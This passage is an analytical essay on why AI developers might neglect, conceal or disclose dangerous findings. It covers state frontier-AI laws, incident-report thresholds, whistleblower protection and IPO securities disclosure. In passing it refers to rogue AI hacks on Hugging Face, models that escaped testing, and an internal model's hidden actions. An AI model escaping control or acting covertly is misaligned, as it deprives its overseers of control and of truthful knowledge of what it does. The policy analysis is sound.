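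Dominance has no fixed effect on concealment because it can reduce both the chance of exposure and the cost of acting. In the example of the internal model, suppose a secure lead cuts the chance of exposure from 14.5% to 5%, so the expected loss from silence falls to $200 million. If the lead also cuts the cost of acting from $1 billion to $100 million, the company should now act, even though it could keep the secret more easily than before. If the cost of acting falls only to $300 million, silence is still the less expensive choice.

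Dominance has a simpler effect on neglect, which it should make less likely because a company with time to spare can check its results. But time doesn't guarantee that it will, since NASA had no competitor launching shuttles and still got used to scorched O-rings.

No AI developer currently has a secure lead. Huamani describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in steep competition, and Google has models in the same class. A company may believe that its unreleased models put it well ahead, but it cannot be sure what unreleased models its competitors have.

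### What the law changes

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and these laws all rely on transparency, published safety plans and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold most of the expertise, and then checks what they claim.

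California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely repeats a careless reassurance could therefore still break the law. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This makes it riskier to give a false reason for a redaction, because an investigator may later read the original.

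The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes the loneliness finding. The law does apply to the hidden actions, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal models. The public does not see these summaries. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill's amendments, lawmakers removed the assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules.

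The word "any" leaves a gap because developers must disclose assessments but have no duty to test, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The published plan must explain how the developer assesses internal risks, which partly closes the gap, but the developer writes the plan.

California's AI safety law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the law's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as critical only if it kills or injures someone. McCandlish also blamed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Because the 15 days run from discovery, the deadline doesn't start until the developer notices an escape.

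The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It cuts the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Lawmakers dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection that earlier versions included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A report must state whether the incident involved a model in internal use, and only the attorney general can enforce the Act, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

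Illinois goes furthest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the significant new requirement in the state's law. These annual audits begin in 2028, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| State | In force | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection in the law | Maximum fine for a first violation |
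|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | No | Yes, for some safety staff | $1 million |
| New York | January 2027 | No | No | $1 million |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | $1 million |

A $1 million fine adds little to the $4 billion that exposure would cost the company in the example. Raising the chance of exposure has much more effect. If an auditor had a 20% chance of finding the hidden result about the internal model, the overall chance of exposure would rise from 14.5% to 32%. The expected loss from silence would then be about $1.3 billion, and the company should act. However, the compliance audit that Latham & Watkins describe checks whether the developer followed its own plan, so an auditor could approve a company whose plan never mentioned the danger.

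Whistleblower protection also affects the chance of exposure. SB 53 stops developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities, or a responsible person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed the rule and removed protection for contractors. An engineer who finds the hidden actions while fixing something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* indicates that Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations.

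SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to claim neglect. Large developers must let covered staff raise concerns anonymously, give them monthly updates on the company's response, and normally pass the concerns to officers and directors every quarter. An investigator could then establish when senior people heard of a danger, which took Valukas and the prosecutors a great deal of work at General Motors.

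Anthropic has had another reason to disclose dangers since it sold shares to the public. It raised about $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026). Under American law, if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out something the law requires, buyers can generally recover their losses from the company even if nobody meant to deceive them. If the falsehood or omission caused the shares to fall 10% below the offer price, the claims could reach about $8 billion. Because ignorance is no defence for the company, it has less to gain from deliberately avoiding bad news before the sale.

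The rule is looser for what a company tells investors later, because investors who sue must usually show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence does not break the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that says little about its internal models therefore takes less legal risk than one that reassures people about them.

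Anthropic's filing contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that they covered models that had escaped testing. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else. If the lonely users never sue or cancel their subscriptions, the harm to them may never affect the share price. Going public can even discourage leaks, because employees who own shares lose money when bad news gets out.

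### How likely each explanation is

The estimates below are rough and concern the main reason why one of these results, or a strong suspicion of one, goes no further at a leading developer in a close race. "Honest secrecy" means withholding details for genuine reasons of security or competition.

| Kind of result | Neglect | Deliberate ignorance | Concealment | Honest secrecy | Shelving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
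| A flaw with a cheap repair | 70% | 5% | 10% | 15% | – |
| A harm built into a profitable feature | 25% | 40% | 30% | 5% | – |
| Evidence that a model or method is too dangerous to continue | 45% | 10% | 20% | 25% | – |
| A safety technique that costs speed or sales | 75% | – | – | 15% | 10% |

The first and last rows are the most reliable, because the company gains little by hiding a flaw it can repair cheaply or by keeping an expensive technique from its competitors. The main doubt about the last row is whether developers fear that regulators would require a technique that works. If they do, shelving could be two or three times as likely.

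Deliberate ignorance narrowly ranks first in the second row. No state's AI safety law requires a developer to study slow harms to its users, and not studying them is safer for the developer than hiding a finished report. But chatbot companies collect so much information about their users that they may find the harm without looking for it. They would then have something to conceal, and concealment would rank first.

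The third row is the least certain and matters most. A secure lead would make it less likely that such a finding went no further, since the company would have time to pause. If it still went no further, hurry would be a less convincing explanation, and the probability of concealment might rise to 30%.

Critics could fairly object that "neglect" suggests an oversight, even when managers have read a clear warning and carried on. The term is not meant to indicate how much blame they deserve. Openly continuing with a model that a company's own researchers consider too dangerous could be worse than concealing a minor fault.

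The same objection gives a reason to doubt that developers need to conceal anything. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they bought $81 billion of its shares anyway. If admitting a danger in general terms does a company so little harm, the company has little reason to deny it. It has a much stronger reason to keep a particular test result private, because a regulator could use that result to stop a particular model.
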